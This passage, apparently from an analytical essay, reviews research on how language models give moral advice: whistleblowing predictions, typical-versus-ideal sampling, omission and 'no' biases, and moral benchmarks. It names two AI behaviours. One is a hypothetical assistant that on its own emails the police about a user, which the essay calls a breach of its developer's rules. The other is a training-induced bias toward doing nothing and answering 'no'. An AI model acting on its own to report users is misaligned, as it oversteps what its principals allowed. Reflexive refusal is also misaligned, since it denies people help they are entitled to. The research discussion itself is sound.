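The researchers worry that a model that predicts one thing and recommends another will give advice that seems detached from how people live. They also suggest that giving little weight to loyalty is "culturally selective", because many moral traditions, including some in East and South Asia, recognize duties that depend on a person's role and relationships.

A designer could reply that she wants this gap. If people often protect relatives who have beaten someone badly, a machine that learned to do the same would copy a failing. An adviser who recommended only what people already do would also be of little use. Kim and colleagues' case for anchored alignment depends on separating what people do from what they ought to do, and these models seem to make that separation.

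This reply is convincing if loyalty is merely a temptation, but loyalty may sometimes be a good reason not to report. German law lets close relatives of a defendant refuse to testify, which suggests that lawmakers saw family loyalty as more than a weakness. We can't tell from the reporting rates how much weight loyalty deserves. A low predicted rate also doesn't show that a recommendation to report is mistaken, since people may keep quiet out of fear or because they expect the police to do nothing.

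Even if reporting is right, good advice should account for what people are likely to do. Someone who asks whether to report her brother may need to hear that many people in her position keep quiet, and why, before she can act on a recommendation. Such advice would combine description and prescription, as Kennedy proposed for managers.

An act that is right for a human witness may also be wrong for a machine. Recent versions of the Model Spec forbid the model from making itself an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. According to Anthropic's constitution, an AI could in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct without permission, but Claude should rule this out for now, partly because its judgement is not yet good enough. An assistant that answered "yes" to "Do you report it?" and then emailed the police about a user's expenses would therefore break its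 developer's rules. The study measured answers to a hypothetical question, and a model with access to an email account could act quite differently.

### Between the typical and the ideal

The whistleblower prompts clearly asked for either a description or a prescription. When a prompt doesn't specify which, a model's answer may mix the two. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a model picks one of many possible cases, its choice reflects both what is common and what is ideal.

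*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) describes an experiment on quantities such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. In separate conversations, a model gave the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind. If the first number that came to mind were purely descriptive, it should not lean away from the average towards the ideal. The paper reports that it did lean that way across 500 concepts and 15 models, and that the effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more post-training.

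An earlier version of the work, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), shows how such a test can mislead. In 24 of 36 categories, GPT-4's first number was on the same side of its stated average as the ideal. But many of these numbers were close to 3 whatever the question, including 3.7 calories a day and 3.35 per cent of students cheating in an exam. A program that always answered 3 would have been on the ideal side in 26 of the 36 categories, because most of the averages were above 3 and most of the ideals were lower than the averages.

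An experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", is more convincing. The prompt gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, which averaged about 45. One version described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades to people who did more of it, while another gave better grades to those who did less. The model reported the average accurately each time, but the first number it gave moved towards the hours with the best grades. The distribution of hours was the same in both versions, so the values must have caused the shift, although praise for glubbing may also have suggested that the questioner wanted a high number.

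When GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated how long patients would take to recover, its estimates tended to be shorter than its own stated average, so a hospital that used them to plan its beds could run short. People also mix the common with the ideal when they say what first comes to mind, but a model that does the same isn't necessarily imitating them successfully. According to the summary, the models' ideals often conflicted with people's, and in that case the answers describe neither what is typical nor what people want.

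### Biases in moral advice

A model can also give moral advice that matches neither human judgement nor any plausible principle. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people in a series of studies. The first used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the participants. When a cost-benefit calculation conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the participants, usually favouring doing nothing over acting.

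The second study, with 474 participants, found that most models also leaned towards answering "no", whereas people did not. Suppose a man asks a model whether he should tell a friend about her husband's affair, and then asks whether he should keep it from her. If the model answers no to both questions, it has advised him to keep quiet and also to speak. Utilitarians and Kantians may disagree about what he should do, but neither would let the answer depend on how he phrased the question.

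A third study, with 491 participants, used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models again showed both biases and the participants showed neither. Cheung and colleagues then compared versions of one model with and without chatbot training, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases. That is plausible, since training that rewards caution could teach a model that "no" and "do nothing" are safe answers. But doing nothing is often harmful, for example when someone needs help.

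The altruism is a failure if the aim is to simulate Americans, but it may be a success if the aim is to give good advice. Contradictory answers to the same dilemma are a fault for either purpose.

Changes unrelated to morality can also alter the results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models gave different answers when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that some earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Forcing a choice can also hide a model's preferred response. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes replied that they had no moral preferences, and the researchers told them to pick an option anyway. Declining to choose may be an important part of how a system that gives advice behaves.

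### What moral benchmarks measure

Developers often compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. Kierans and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and related evaluations of moral reasoning. They class four as tests of agreement with human judgements or values and five as tests of reasoning based on moral theories. This count does not support their claim that the field concentrates on human values, so the claim rests on their reading of the wider literature.

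Their stronger finding is that none of the nine has everything needed to test whether a model can apply moral principles. Such a test needs a shared account of what each theory requires, and ways to assess the model's reasoning and check whether it noticed the morally relevant facts. Without a shared account, one benchmark's version of utilitarianism may differ from another's, so a model could pass one and fail the other.

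*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested agreement by giving 52 models dilemmas from the Moral Machine and measuring how far their choices were from those of human visitors. Proprietary models and large open ones were fairly close to people, but newer versions of a model were not always closer than older ones. Whether lower agreement is bad depends on the purpose. For example, the visitors preferred to save executives over homeless people, so a model that moved away from this preference might well be better despite its lower agreement score.

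Other benchmarks are presented as tests of principles but still measure values. Kierans and colleagues criticize the LLM Ethics Benchmark, which defines moral reasoning as weighing considerations and applying principles to reach a justified conclusion. But its scores depend on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns people treat as moral, such as care and fairness. The theory was designed to describe these concerns and doesn't specify which action they require.

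Kierans and colleagues point out that concern about harm does not settle a verdict, and this applies to the "care/harm" foundation. Two models could both score highly on it but give different verdicts on whether to report a brother who has shoved someone in a corridor, if one adds up all the harms and the other puts the victim's claim to justice first.

Fairness is no more specific, because people can appeal to it for four different ways of dividing the same pay. Suppose two people together earn £300 for a job, and one worked two hours while the other worked one. An equal split would give them £150 each, and a split by hours worked would give them £200 and £100. Someone who cares about need might give more to the poorer worker, and someone who cares about procedure would ask what the two had agreed beforehand.

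Looking at a model's reasons doesn't automatically solve the problem. Kierans and colleagues point out that a model can gain marks for listing a consideration that plays no part in its conclusion, or lose them for leaving a sound step unstated. The MoReBench benchmark corrects its scores for length so that long-winded answers have no advantage, but this can reward answers that reveal very little reasoning. Kierans and colleagues therefore want separate scores for the reasoning and the verdict, and datasets built with help from specialists in several moral theories.

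### Perceived moral expertise

Some studies ask people to judge a model's moral advice. Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. People also rated moral justifications from a GPT model above those from a representative sample of Americans.

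These studies test more than whether a model picks the majority's answer, because the raters also considered its explanations. But when most raters call a piece of advice "correct", this shows only that it seems correct to them, as the word "perceived" in the paper's title reflects. A persuasive argument can contain a gap that few readers notice.

Post-training makes high ratings even weaker evidence of expertise. Developers train models to produce answers that raters prefer, so a model may become good at sounding thoughtful without becoming as good at working out what a principle requires. The human columnist, by contrast, writes for readers who may enjoy an unexpected answer. The ratings do help predict whom people will trust, which gives developers a reason to check the advice carefully.

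Ratings may also reflect what people believe about the source. *A moral Turing test* (2026) showed 153 participants verdicts and justifications from people and from two GPT-3.5 models, and asked them whether each came from a human or an AI. The models were already several years old when the study came out in August 2026, so its results may not apply to current assistants.

To test expertise more directly, researchers could have ethicists check, without knowing who wrote the answers, whether a model's reasons support its verdict under a stated theory. Researchers could also change one morally relevant fact, such as whether a patient understood the treatment he refused, and see whether the verdict changes as the theory requires. These tests would measure skill in applying the theory, even if the public disliked the answers, but they could not show that the theory is right.
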